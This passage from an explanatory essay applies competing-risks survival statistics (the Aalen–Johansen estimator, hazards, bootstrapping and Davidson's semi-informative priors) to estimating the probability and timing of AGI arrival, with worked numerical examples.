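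*Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* partly avoids that problem because the researchers calculated every estimate themselves from trial records. Ten organisations supplied 17 trials covering 186 types of side effect. On average, the naive estimate was 1.21 times the Aalen–Johansen estimate. It also put 16 of the 186 side effects in a higher official frequency category, such as "very common" instead of "common".

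The most extreme case involved 274 patients, of whom three had the side effect. Another 17 died first, and 180 had another competing event, such as stopping treatment. The naive estimate was 20.8% and the Aalen–Johansen estimate was 3.7%. With only three cases, the ratio of the two estimates is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 17. The trials were also a convenience sample, and 12 of them were in cancer, where competing events tend to be common and early.

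In the SAVVY analysis, counting death as the only competing event and treating the rest as censoring still gave an estimate 1.17 times the full Aalen–Johansen figure. Counting deaths removed only a small part of the error because most of the competing events in these trials were not deaths. Similarly, a forecaster who allows for extinction but forgets permanent collapse still censors some futures in which AGI can no longer arrive. If permanent collapse is more likely than extinction, most of the error may remain.

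The researchers also tested the assumption of constant hazards, which a forecaster makes when applying one yearly risk to every year. Under this assumption, estimates averaged 2.10 times the Aalen–Johansen figure when competing events were ignored and 1.13 times when they were included. In these trials, ignoring competing events caused more error than assuming constant hazards.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *The C-index illusion* (da Silva and Alvares, 2026) examined 6,457 loans from Bondora, a peer-to-peer lending platform. A borrower who repays early can no longer default, so early repayment competes with default. Treating early repayment as censoring put the risk of default within 12 months at 22.2%, while the correct estimate was 20.0%. The gap narrowly exceeded the two-point threshold set in advance, and whether the result met the full test depended on how one reads a rule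 about the number of credit ratings affected. Neither point casts doubt on the gap itself, which had a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.4 points.

The gap ranged from 0.2 points for loans with the safest credit rating to 3.9 points for those with the riskiest. Jeanselme and colleagues warn about similar unevenness in medicine, where the naive method overstates risk most for the people most likely to experience a competing event first. Applying a correction that is right for the whole population can therefore give the wrong estimate for every group in it.

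The naive curve can overstate arrival more in one scenario than in another, which can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the arrival hazard is 5% a year and the prevention hazard is 3% in a race between rival states, and that they are 4% and 0.5% under cautious development. After 50 years, the naive curve gives AGI a 91.8% chance of having arrived in the race and 86.5% under caution, so racing appears to make arrival more likely. The cumulative incidence is 61.4% in the race and 79.5% under caution. AGI comes sooner in the racing futures that survive, but fewer racing futures ever reach it because prevention happens first in many more of them.

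## Estimating the curve from many histories

A forecaster with records of many histories can estimate the cumulative incidence of AGI by counting, with an adjustment for records that stop early. The histories might be runs of a simulation model. Each run starts from today, draws values for unknowns such as the yearly risk of a final war, and continues until AGI arrives, an event prevents it, or the program stops. The histories might instead be a reference class, a set of past cases that the forecaster takes to resemble AGI, such as long-sought technologies, some of them built and some abandoned.

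We can't estimate the curve from our own world's history alone, because neither AGI nor an event that prevents it has happened yet. That history would give an estimate of 0% up to today and none for later dates.

### The Aalen–Johansen formula

The Aalen–Johansen estimator is the standard method. van Hage, le Cessie and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly robust estimation of marginal cumulative incidence curves for competing risk analysis*, set it out in a form that needs only counts. Adapted to AGI, it is

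F̂(t) = Σ Ŝ(tⱼ−) × aⱼ / nⱼ, summed over all event dates tⱼ up to t

Ŝ(t) = Π (1 − (aⱼ + pⱼ) / nⱼ), multiplied over the same dates

The hats mark estimates. The terms are:

- tⱼ is a date on which AGI arrives, or a preventing event happens, in at least one history.
- nⱼ is the number of histories still at risk just before that date, meaning that they are still running and event-free.
- aⱼ is the number of histories in which AGI arrives on that date, and pⱼ is the number in which a preventing event happens.
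- Ŝ(tⱼ−) is the estimated event-free probability just before that date.

This is the earlier integral for F(t) written in counts, with aⱼ/nⱼ as the estimated arrival hazard. Replacing aⱼ with pⱼ in the first line gives Ĝ(t), the estimate for preventing events.

A preventing event lowers both n and Ŝ, while a run that stops before either AGI or a preventing event occurs lowers only n.

### Ten simulated futures

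Suppose a forecaster runs an invented model ten times. AGI arrives in five runs, in years 5, 12, 20, 30 and 50. In two runs, an event that prevents AGI happens, in years 8 and 25. The program stops the other three runs in years 15, 40 and 60, with neither event having happened.

| Year | What happens | Runs at risk | Arrival, F̂ | Prevention, Ĝ | Neither, Ŝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Arrival | 10 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
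| 8 | Prevention | 9 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| 12 | Arrival | 8 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| 15 | Run stops | 7 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| 20 | Arrival | 6 | 31.7% | 10.0% | 58.3% |
| 25 | Prevention | 5 | 31.7% | 21.7% | 46.7% |
| 30 | Arrival | 4 | 43.3% | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| 40 | Run stops | 3 | 43.3% | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| 50 | Arrival | 2 | 60.8% | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| 60 | Run stops | 1 | 60.8% | 21.7% | 17.5% |

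In year 20, for example, six runs are at risk and the event-free probability is 70%. AGI arrives in one of the six, which adds 70% × 1/6, or 11.7 percentage points, to F̂.

Each arrival before year 15 adds only 10 points. Like the Kaplan–Meier method, the estimator shares out the points of stopped runs equally among the runs still going, so each of the six runs left after year 15 counts for 11.7 points, and each of the two left after year 40 counts for 17.5. Unlike the naive curve, it doesn't share out the points of runs that ended in prevention.

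### Checking the sum

For the same ten runs, the Kaplan–Meier survival estimate for arrival at year 60 is 9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 24.6%. The naive probability of arrival is therefore 75.4%, compared with a cumulative incidence of 60.8%. For prevention, the survival estimate is 8/9 × 4/5, or 71.1%, so the naive probability is 28.9%, compared with a cumulative incidence of 21.7%.

The naive figures add up to 104%, which is impossible for shares of the same runs, so at least one of them must be wrong.

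A total below 100% doesn't show that the curves are right. At year 30, the naive figures are 50.8% and 28.9%, which add up to an unremarkable 79.7%. Yet the naive figure for arrival is already 7.5 points too high. As long as no arrival shares a date with a preventing event, the total of the naive curves is

100% − Ŝ(t) + (naive arrival × naive prevention)

The sum of the naive figures exceeds 100% only when their product is larger than the event-free probability. This happens at year 60, when the product is 21.8% and the event-free probability is 17.5%. At year 30 the product is 14.7% and the event-free probability is 35.0%, so the sum stays below 100% and doesn't reveal the error.

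Adding the event-free probability makes the check much stricter. At year 30 the three figures then total 114.7%, which exposes the error. But this works only if the forecaster calculated the event-free probability separately. Someone who combines the naive 75.4% for arrival with the correct 21.7% for prevention, and calls the rest "neither", gets exactly 100%. The error still shows in the 2.9% left for "neither", which is far below the 17.5% estimated from the runs.

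### When every run is complete

If no run stops early, the estimator is just the fraction of runs in which AGI has arrived. With N runs at the start and nⱼ still going just before an event, the event-free probability is nⱼ/N. Each term in the formula becomes

(nⱼ / N) × (aⱼ / nⱼ) = aⱼ / N

The number of runs still going cancels out, so the terms add up to total arrivals divided by total runs. If the runs that stopped in years 15 and 40 had continued to year 60 with neither event, the estimates would be 50% for arrival, 20% for prevention and 30% for neither.

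That simple fraction is too low when some runs have stopped. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* explains that the fraction estimates the probability that the event happens and is observed before the record ends. In the original ten runs, it gives 50% for arrival, as if the stopped runs could never have reached AGI. Discarding the three stopped runs gives five out of seven, or 71%, partly because this throws away a run known to have reached year 60 without AGI.

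A forecaster who controls the simulation can usually avoid the problem by continuing every run until its first event or the horizon. Forecasters need the full estimator mainly when runs take a lot of compute, or when the histories are real and some are unfinished.

### How much the estimate varies by chance

Another ten runs of the same model would give a different answer. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For complete runs it is

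√(F(1 − F) / N)

If the true probability is 50%, the standard error is 15.8 percentage points with ten runs and 1.6 points with 1,000. Making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

Stopped runs require a longer formula. Dobler, Beyersmann and Pauly (2015), in *Non-strange Weird Resampling for Complex Survival Data*, give the variance of the estimator in large samples, and putting the estimates into it yields

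Var F̂(t) ≈ Σ aⱼ (1 − Ĝ(tⱼ−) − F̂(t))² / nⱼ² + Σ pⱼ (F̂(t) − F̂(tⱼ−))² / nⱼ²

The first sum covers chance variation in the number of arrivals. The second covers chance variation in preventing events, which matter because each one removes a run that could have reached AGI later. Events count for more when few runs are left, since nⱼ is in the denominator.

For the ten futures, the standard error at year 60 is 14.6 points, so an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 32% to 89%. More than a third of the variance comes from the single arrival in year 50, when only two runs were still at risk. Because few patients may still be at risk late in a study, the SAVVY researchers planned to compare their methods at earlier dates as well. A forecaster can show the number of runs at risk beneath the curve, so that readers can see where the estimate is based on very few runs.

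An interval of two standard errors on each side can also include impossible values. At year 5, where the estimate is 10%, the interval starts below zero. Statistical software can avoid this by calculating the interval on a transformed scale and converting it back.

These intervals apply to one date at a time. A band that contains the whole curve from 2030 to 2060 with 95% confidence has to be wider. Its width depends on how errors at different dates are related, and Dobler and colleagues recommend working this out by resampling.

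### Resampling the runs

The bootstrap, the most common form of resampling, replaces the variance formula with repeated calculation. The forecaster draws ten runs at random from the original ten with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The forecaster then recalculates F̂ from the runs drawn. After 1,000 or so repetitions, the spread of the results estimates the standard error.

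Resampling is especially useful for comparisons. *Multiply-robust Estimator of Cumulative Incidence Function Difference for Right-Censored Competing Risks Data* (2025) recommends it for the difference between two groups' curves because the variance formula for its own method is hard to apply. A forecaster comparing a scenario in which states race with one in which development is cautious would resample each scenario's runs separately and record the difference between the curves each time. To measure how far the naive curve exceeds the correct one, the forecaster should calculate both from each resample, as the SAVVY plan does, because errors in two estimates from the same runs are related.

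Dobler and Titman (2017), in *Time-dynamic inference for non-Markov transition probabilities under independent right-censoring*, prove that bootstrapping whole histories gives the correct distribution in large samples, including when some records stop early. Their proof covers a general method that includes the Aalen–Johansen estimator. Dobler (2014), in *Direct Bootstrapping and Permuting of Observations fail for Aalen-Johansen Estimators*, argues that resampling the observations distorts the variance even when every history is complete, and gives cumulative incidence as an example. This can't be right for complete runs, because the estimate is then a simple fraction and resampling the runs reproduces the usual variance of a fraction, F(1 − F)/N.

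A different shortcut, resampling pieces of the estimator's error instead of whole histories, does understate the uncertainty. Dobler and Pauly (2014), in *How to Bootstrap Aalen-Johansen Processes for Competing Risks?*, split the error into two pieces per history, one for each kind of event. The analyst has to subtract the average piece before resampling, which removes some of the real variation. In the earlier example with hazards of 4% a year for arrival and 1% for prevention, their formula implies a standard error about 9% too small at 20 years if every run is complete. The "wild bootstrap" avoids this problem by multiplying each piece by a random number with mean zero and variance one, so no subtraction is needed. But a forecaster with a file of simulated futures can simply resample whole runs.

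The runs must also be independent. Suppose half of a model's plausible settings give AGI a 30% chance by 2060 and the other half give it 70%. A forecaster draws ten settings at random and runs each 1,000 times. Treating these as 10,000 independent runs gives a standard error of 0.5 points. The actual standard error is about 6 points, because the result depends mostly on which ten settings were drawn. The forecaster should either resample settings, keeping each setting's runs together, or draw new settings for every run.

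### More runs do not make the model right

If the forecaster draws new settings for each of a million runs, the standard error falls to 0.05 percentage points. This means only that the forecaster knows precisely what the model implies. It is not evidence that 30% and 70% were the right figures, that the two halves deserved equal weight, or that the model included everything that could prevent AGI.

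A simulation by Dobler and Titman shows how extra data can make a wrong assumption more misleading. They generated patients who moved between health and illness before dying, and whose later risk of illness depended on whether they had been ill at a particular earlier time. The general Aalen–Johansen method for such data assumes that a patient's future risks depend only on their present state. Its 95% confidence intervals for the time that patients would spend healthy contained the true value in 92% of datasets with 50 patients, but in only 86% of those with 200, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

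That assumption doesn't affect the ten futures, which all start in the same state and end at their first event. It would matter to a forecaster who added a "recovering from a war" state and asked how likely AGI was in futures that were still recovering in 2050. The chance might also depend on how long ago the war happened.

A forecaster can best show uncertainty about a model by running different versions of it. If one defensible version gives a 35% chance of AGI by 2060 and another gives 65%, the forecaster should report both, because the gap between them matters far more than the standard error of either.

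### Runs that stop for a reason related to the outcome

The estimator assumes that when a run stops is unrelated to what would have happened next. This is true if a power cut stops the run. But if the program tends to crash when AI progress becomes very fast, the stopped runs were closer to AGI than the others, and the estimate will be too low. If it tends to stop when a run becomes long and uneventful, the estimate will probably be too high.

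A forecaster can sometimes correct for this by grouping the runs. *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker version of the assumption, in which stopping has to be unrelated to the outcome only among cases with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose 100 runs assume fast growth in computing power and 100 assume slow growth. There are no preventing events, and nothing happens before year 20, when half of the fast runs crash. AGI arrives by year 60 in 40 of the 50 surviving fast runs and in 20 of the slow ones. Pooling all the runs gives 60 out of 150, or 40%. Estimating each group separately gives 80% and 20%, which average to 50%. The pooled figure is too low because the crashes removed half of the fast runs and none of the slow ones.

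If the reason for stopping isn't on record, the forecaster can still calculate the lowest and highest possible estimates. In the ten-future example, only the runs that stopped in years 15 and 40 have unknown outcomes at year 60. If AGI would have arrived by then in both, the share of the ten runs with AGI is 70%, and if it would have arrived in neither, the share is 50%. When this range is too wide to be useful, restarting the stopped runs is better than any statistical correction.

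A crash should not count as a preventing event, even though the SAVVY researchers counted some early stops as competing events. If it did, the estimate would be the chance that AGI arrives before the program crashes, but the forecaster wants to know whether AGI arrives at all.

### Reference classes that leave out the failures

Records of past technologies have a different weakness, because people tend to remember the projects that succeeded. In a hypothetical group of 100 projects, 40 deliver what they promised within 30 years, 50 close for good without delivering, and 10 are still going when the 30 years end. The probability of delivery within 30 years is 40%. If the forecaster's list omits the 50 closed projects, the estimate rises to 40 out of 50, or 80%.

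Leaving out the failures is at least as bad as treating them as censored. Censoring a project that closed in its twentieth year still counts it as running without success until then. Omitting the failures removes that time from the data and gives F/(1 − G), the upper limit on the naive curve. The Aalen–Johansen estimator can't correct for the omission, because it can only count the projects on the list.

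It is safer to choose the list before looking at the outcomes. For example, a forecaster could take every technology named in a set of predictions from 1970 and find out what happened to each. The SAVVY organisers similarly required companies to register their trials before analysing them.

Some projects are missing because they ended before anyone started keeping records. A database that begins in 1990 includes a project from 1975 only if that project survived for 15 years. Counting it as at risk from its first year would make early failure look rarer than it was. Statisticians call this kind of omission left truncation, and the estimator can allow for it by including the project in nⱼ only from its fifteenth year. Dobler and Pauly's methods cover such late entries as well as early stops. The adjustment doesn't help with a list compiled from known successes.

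The forecaster also has to decide what counts as one history. When a company abandons a project, another company may still build the technology. Many groups are pursuing AGI, so histories of whole technologies are a closer match than histories of single companies. If nobody is working on a technology but someone could revive it, it is still event-free, and its record is censored at today's date. Recording it as prevention would repeat the mistake of treating a delay as permanent.

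Even if the list of past technologies is complete, the technologies on it may not resemble AGI. A standard error calculated from 100 of them reflects the variation among them, but not the uncertainty about whether AGI belongs in the same group.

### Software

Several free packages do the calculation. The etm package for the programming language R produces both the Aalen–Johansen estimate and the naive curve, according to the SAVVY plan. In SAS, a commercial package, recent versions of the lifetest procedure do the calculation when the user names the event of interest with the failcode option.

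In Python, scikit-survival's *Analysis of Competing Risks* demonstrates the function `cumulative_incidence_competing_risks` on data from 35 bone marrow transplant patients, 15 of whom relapsed and nine of whom died from the transplant. The user supplies a time for each history and a code for how it ended, with 0 for censoring and 1, 2 and so on for each kind of event. If the user codes events that prevent AGI as 0, the function returns the naive curve without an error message.

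The function returns the curve for any event first, then one for each kind of event. For the ten futures, the first curve would reach 82.5% at year 60, which is the probability that either AGI or a preventing event has happened. The guide also wrongly describes cumulative incidence as the probability of relapse "given that the patient has not died from other causes". The function's output is a share of all patients, including those who died.

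Other programs fit models that predict a separate curve for each history from its characteristics, such as a project's budget. The average of those predictions over all the histories should be close to the Aalen–Johansen curve. Alberge and colleagues ran this comparison on cancer data and found that the averages from several recent machine-learning models were not close to it, so plotting the two curves together is a useful check before relying on such a model.

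## Calculating the curve from judged yearly risks

Most AGI forecasters rely on judgment because they have no record of past cases to count. A forecaster might judge, for example, that in any given year AGI has about a 4% chance of arriving and that an event that permanently rules it out has a 0.3% chance of occurring. These two yearly risks are enough to calculate the whole curve.

### From a judgement to a hazard

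A hazard is a rate among only those futures in which neither event has happened yet. Forecasters often think instead of the share of all futures in which AGI arrives in a particular year. If someone puts the chance that AGI arrives during 2060 at 2%, and the chance that neither event happens before 2060 at 40%, the arrival hazard for 2060 is 2/40, or 5%. Entering 2% as the hazard would make the curve too low.

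Preventing events are rare, so it is easier to judge their risk over a long period and convert it. Take a forecaster who thinks that extinction or permanent collapse would have a 20% chance of happening within 75 years if AGI never arrived. The yearly hazard is

−ln(1 − 0.20) / 75 = 0.30%

Dividing 20% by 75 gives 0.27%, which is slightly too low. The 0.30% figure assumes that the 20% is the risk if AGI never arrived. If the 20% already allows for AGI arriving first in many futures, the true hazard is higher than 0.30%.

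The yearly hazards of different events that would prevent AGI add up. If the yearly hazard is 0.15% for a final war, 0.1% for a lethal pandemic and 0.05% for permanent collapse, the total is 0.3%.

A forecaster with a few records can also estimate hazards from them. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* uses the incidence density, which is the number of events divided by the total time at risk. The ten simulated futures in the previous section ran for a total of 265 years, with five AGI arrivals and two preventing events, so the hazards are 1.9% a year for arrival and 0.75% a year for prevention. If both hazards were constant, AGI would have a 56.8% chance of arriving by year 60. The Aalen–Johansen estimate from the same runs was 60.8%.

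### The integral and the spreadsheet

With λ for the arrival hazard and μ for the total hazard of preventing events, the cumulative incidence of AGI is

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) exp(−∫₀ᵘ [λ(v) + μ(v)] dv) du

This is the earlier integral with the event-free probability written out. *Studying Competing Events with Federated Cumulative Incidence Curves* (2026) gives the same formula for any number of competing events, with all their hazards summed inside the exponential.

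Nobody needs to solve the integral by hand, because a spreadsheet can do it one year at a time. Let aₖ and bₖ be the arrival and prevention hazards in year k. Start with S₀ = 1 and with F₀ and G₀ at zero, then fill in each row from the one above:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ × exp(−(aₖ + bₖ))

Fₖ = Fₖ₋₁ + (Sₖ₋₁ − Sₖ) × aₖ / (aₖ + bₖ)

Gₖ = Gₖ₋₁ + (Sₖ₋₁ − Sₖ) × bₖ / (aₖ + bₖ)

The first line removes the futures in which something happens during the year. The other two divide those futures between arrival and prevention in proportion to the hazards. In a year when both hazards are zero, nothing changes. With hazards of 4% and 0.3%, the rows look like this:

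| Year | Event-free at start | Arrivals in the year | Preventions in the year | F at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 3.92% | 0.29% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 3.75% | 0.28% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 91.8% | 3.59% | 0.27% | 11.3% |
| 75 | 4.2% | 0.16% | 0.01% | 89.3% |

A common shortcut is to treat 4% and 0.3% as plain yearly probabilities and multiply each by the event-free share. That gives 89.6% after 75 years instead of 89.3%, which is close enough for most purposes.

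The shortcut becomes less reliable when the yearly risks are large, because both events could fall in the same year and the forecaster has to decide which came first. *Nonparametric Efficient Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* (2026) multiplies the chance of the outcome in each period by the chance that no competing event happens in that period, which in effect puts the competing event first. If the yearly chances are 30% for arrival and 20% for prevention, this rule gives a 24% chance of arrival in the first year, while putting arrival first gives 30%. The exponential version avoids the choice because both hazards act throughout the year. Using shorter periods, such as months, also makes the difference small.

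### Constant hazards

If the hazards never change, the whole spreadsheet reduces to one formula. Write a for the arrival hazard and b for the prevention hazard:

F(t) = a/(a + b) × (1 − exp(−(a + b)t))

The part in brackets is the probability that a first event of any kind has happened by time t, and the fraction in front is the share of first events that are arrivals. The naive curve is 1 − exp(−at).

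The table compares a fast and a slow arrival hazard over 75 years. In both cases b is 0.3% a year.

| | a = 4% | a = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Naive probability of arrival | 95.0% | 52.8% |
| Correct probability of arrival, F | 89.3% | 47.9% |
| Preventing event came first, G | 6.7% | 14.4% |
| Neither has happened, S | 4.0% | 37.7% |
| Years until the naive curve reaches 50% | 17 | 69 |
| Years until F reaches 50% | 18 | 81 |

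The naive curve is about five points too high in each column, but correcting it affects the median date very differently. When a is 4%, AGI usually arrives before a competing event can prevent it, and the correction delays the median by about seven months. When a is 1%, the curve rises so slowly near 50% that the correction delays the median by more than 11 years. If the arrival hazard is low, a forecaster who publishes only a median date could therefore make a large error without noticing.

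The formula also shows which judgement deserves more thought. At a = 1%, doubling b to 0.6% lowers the 75-year probability from 47.9% to 43.7%, while doubling a to 2% instead raises it to 71.5%. At a = 4%, the two matter about equally, since doubling b lowers the probability by five percentage points and doubling a raises it by seven.

### The ceiling and the missing median

As t grows, F(t) levels off at a/(a + b), the probability that AGI ever arrives if both hazards stay constant. The SAVVY researchers describe the same fraction as the probability that a patient ever has the side effect.

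For a = 4% and b = 0.3%, the ceiling is 93.0%, so AGI never arrives in 7.0% of futures. For a = 1% and the same b, the ceiling is 76.9%, so AGI never arrives in 23.1% of futures. The naive curve approaches 100% in both cases, so a forecaster who uses it unintentionally rules out the possibility that AGI never arrives.

If the two hazards are equal, the ceiling is exactly 50%. With a and b both at 1%, F is 38.8% after 75 years and keeps rising, but it never reaches 50%. No median date exists. The naive curve still gives one, 69 years from now. In general, F reaches 50% only if a is larger than b, and then it does so after

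−ln(1 − (a + b)/(2a)) / (a + b) years

When b is at least as large as a, the logarithm is undefined and a spreadsheet will return an error. The forecaster should then report "no median" along with the ceiling, and should not lower b to avoid the error.

The ceiling depends heavily on the distant future, which forecasters know least about. Suppose a is 1% and b is 0.3% for 75 years, after which humanity becomes safe from extinction and collapse while work on AGI continues at the same rate. The probability that AGI never arrives is then only 14.4%, the chance that prevention comes first during those 75 years. If people instead lose interest in AGI and the arrival hazard falls to zero, the probability that AGI never arrives rises, because it also includes futures in which neither event happens. A statement such as "AGI has a 77% chance of ever arriving" therefore depends on the assumption that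 today's rates continue for centuries.

### Hazards that change over time

Few people believe that the chance of AGI is the same every year. The forecaster can enter a different hazard for each year in the rows of the spreadsheet, and the order of these hazards affects the cumulative incidence even when their totals don't change. In each of the five cases in the invented example below, the arrival hazard averages 3% a year over 75 years and the prevention hazard averages 0.3%. The naive probability of arrival is 89.5% in all five.

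| Arrival hazard | Prevention hazard | F at 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for 25 years, then 4% | 0.9% for 25 years, then none | 73.7% |
| 1% for 25 years, then 4% | 0.3% throughout | 80.7% |
| 3% throughout | 0.3% throughout | 83.3% |
| 4% for 50 years, then 1% | 0.3% throughout | 84.7% |
| 4% for 50 years, then 1% | None for 50 years, then 0.9% | 89.2% |

The naive curve is almost 16 points too high when the danger comes first (top row) and nearly right when it comes last (bottom row). A forecaster who expects a few dangerous decades should assign the risk to those decades, because spreading it evenly over the century would hide most of its effect.

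*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that, apart from superintelligent AI, the largest risks come from new technologies such as synthetic biology, which could eventually allow anyone to cause a catastrophe. If so, the prevention hazard would start low and rise as these technologies spread.

Changing hazards are hard to check because quite different shapes can give similar near-term forecasts. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, fitted lifetime models to records of 504,624 computer drives. Models that made similar forecasts for three years differed by up to 18 percentage points on the chance of surviving 15 years. Those records included 31,881 failures, whereas a forecaster of AGI has no past arrivals to use. It is sensible to try several hazard shapes and show how far apart their forecasts are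 by the horizon.

### Averaging curves instead of hazards

Forecasters are usually unsure of the hazard. For example, a forecaster might see a 50% chance that present methods are close to AGI, with an arrival hazard of 10% a year, and a 50% chance that they are missing something basic, with an arrival hazard of 0.5% a year. The prevention hazard is 0.3% a year in both cases.

The correct method is to draw a curve for each possibility and average the curves. At 75 years the fast curve is at 97.0% and the slow one at 28.2%, so the probability of AGI by then is 62.6%. Averaging the hazards first, which gives 5.25% a year, and drawing one curve puts the probability at 93.1%, which is 30 points too high. The naive curve's overstatement is much smaller than this in all of the examples in this section. Averaging the hazards also puts the median at 14 years instead of 24.

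We can see what goes wrong by imagining 1,000 futures, 500 of each kind. The fast futures soon reach AGI and drop out of the event-free group. After 25 years, 38 of them are still event-free, compared with 409 of the slow ones. The average arrival hazard among the survivors is then 1.3%, not 5.25%, because nearly all of them are slow:

| Years from now | Fast share of event-free futures | Average arrival hazard |
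|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.25% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.15% |
| 25 | 9% | 1.31% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.58% |

Someone who applies 5.25% throughout assumes that half of the event-free futures are still fast after 50 years. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) derives the general rule that, for two groups with constant hazards, the overall hazard at any time is the average of the two, weighted by how many members of each group have survived so far. A single curve is correct if the forecaster recalculates the average hazard this way for every year. It is simpler to keep one spreadsheet per scenario and average the F, G and S columns at the end. The three values add up to one in each scenario, so their averages do too.

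The error from averaging the hazards instead of the curves is small over a short period. In the first year, averaging the hazards gives a 5.1% chance of AGI and averaging the curves gives 5.0%. The gap grows later because futures with high hazards tend to reach AGI early, leaving mostly those with low hazards. Averaging the hazards can therefore be badly wrong for 2100 even though it works for next year.

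Uncertainty about preventing events should also be handled by averaging the curves, but here using the average hazard instead understates the chance of AGI rather than overstates it. Let a be 1%, and let b be either zero or 2% with equal weight. Averaging the curves gives AGI a 41.3% chance within 75 years, while setting b to its average of 1% gives 38.8%. If b is zero, nothing prevents AGI from arriving at any point in the 75 years, and the single average hazard wrongly removes some of those arrivals.

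*Estimating and comparing adverse event probabilities* (2020) carries uncertainty through the formula differently. It treats the closed form as a function of two estimated hazards and calculates how much a small error in each would change the result. This method suits a clinical trial with plenty of events, but not a forecaster whose two candidate values for the arrival hazard differ by a factor of 20, because the formula is too nonlinear between those values.

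The method works the same way with more than two scenarios. A forecaster can draw the hazards at random from a range of plausible values, calculate a curve for each draw and average the curves. The choice of range will probably matter more than the exact shape of any one curve. Amer and Long found something similar for drives, where accounting for differences between drive models improved their forecasts about 4.3 times as much as replacing a simple lifetime curve with a more flexible one. Drives are very different from AGI, but the finding suggests working on the scenarios before refining the hazard within each.

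### Hazards that are linked

Fast AI progress could bring AGI closer and also make a catastrophe before AGI more likely. A scenario with a high arrival hazard should then have a high prevention hazard too. The forecaster has to keep each scenario's two hazards together when averaging across scenarios.

In another invented case, progress is fast or slow with equal probability. The arrival hazard is 10% a year if it is fast and 0.5% if it is slow. The prevention hazard is either 3% or 0.1%, also with equal probability. The results after 75 years depend on how the forecaster pairs them:

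| How the hazards go together | Arrival, F | Prevention, G | Neither, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress is dangerous, slow progress is safe | 53.6% | 14.6% | 31.9% |
| No link, all four pairs equally likely | 54.8% | 27.4% | 17.8% |
| Fast progress is safe, slow progress is dangerous | 56.1% | 40.2% | 3.6% |

The link has surprisingly little effect on the probability of AGI, but it changes the probability of prevention by a factor of almost three. If the 3% hazard accompanies fast progress, it has little time to act because AGI usually arrives within a decade. If it accompanies slow progress, it acts for most of the 75 years. A forecaster who reports only F could ignore the link here, but would need to account for it when also reporting the chance that extinction or collapse comes first.

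Hazards can also be linked year by year within one scenario. A breakthrough in 2035 might raise both hazards from then on, and the forecaster can enter the increase in both columns. If the date of the breakthrough is uncertain, the forecaster makes a separate spreadsheet for each possible date and averages the resulting curves.

### Davidson's falling hazard

The best-known attempt to judge an arrival hazard without studying AI itself is Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort the field was making and that AGI had not arrived. He asked what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive.

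He started from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After N failures, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1/(N + 2). For AGI this is absurdly optimistic at the start, with a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Davidson replaced the 2 with a larger number, m:

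chance of AGI next year = 1/(N + m)

The chance in the first year is then 1/m, and the forecaster chooses m by looking at comparable projects. Davidson's summary of the work, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives an example with m = 100. The chance starts at 1 in 100 and falls to 1 in 164 after the 64 years without AGI from 1957 to 2020. Combining the yearly chances from 2021 to 2036 gives a 9% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2036.

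In Davidson's model, the true yearly chance of AGI never changes. The hazard falls because each year without AGI gives the forecaster evidence that this chance is low. The average hazard in the example with fast and slow futures fell for the same reason. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026), a paper on human mortality, credits Vaupel and Yashin (1985) with showing how a mixture of constant individual hazards produces a falling hazard in the population. It adds that survival figures for a whole population are not enough to tell this apart from a real fall in individual risks.

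Averaging curves from several constant-hazard scenarios already accounts for the evidence that future years without AGI would provide. A forecaster who also lowers the hazard within each scenario for the same reason would count that evidence twice. A falling hazard within a scenario needs a separate cause, such as a shortage of computer chips.

Forecasters can adjust how quickly the yearly chance falls as years pass without AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) compares two settings that both start at 1 in 100. After 100 failed years, the chance is 1 in 200 with Davidson's usual setting and 1 in 110 with a setting that represents much more confidence in the starting figure.

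Davidson preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess. He relied most on ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build. He also looked at how rarely a technology transforms work and society, counting only the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He calls these choices highly subjective, and they largely determine the answer. His range gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

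Davidson was also unsure which first-year chance was right, so he combined several. With fixed, equal weights on 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 9.5%. But if the first-year chance were 1 in 10, AGI would probably have arrived long before 2020. Once he allowed for that, the weight on 1 in 10 fell from 33% to 7.4%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 fell to 5.4%. The weights on any set of scenarios should likewise reflect what has happened up to the date of the forecast. Averaging the scenarios' curves with those weights accounts for the years after it.

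The hazard does not always fall. In the versions where Davidson assumed AGI requires several separate achievements, the yearly chance starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He also tried defining trials by growth in researchers or computing power instead of by calendar years. When those inputs grow quickly, one year contains several trials, which raises the chance of AGI in that year. Weighing these different versions, and starting with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

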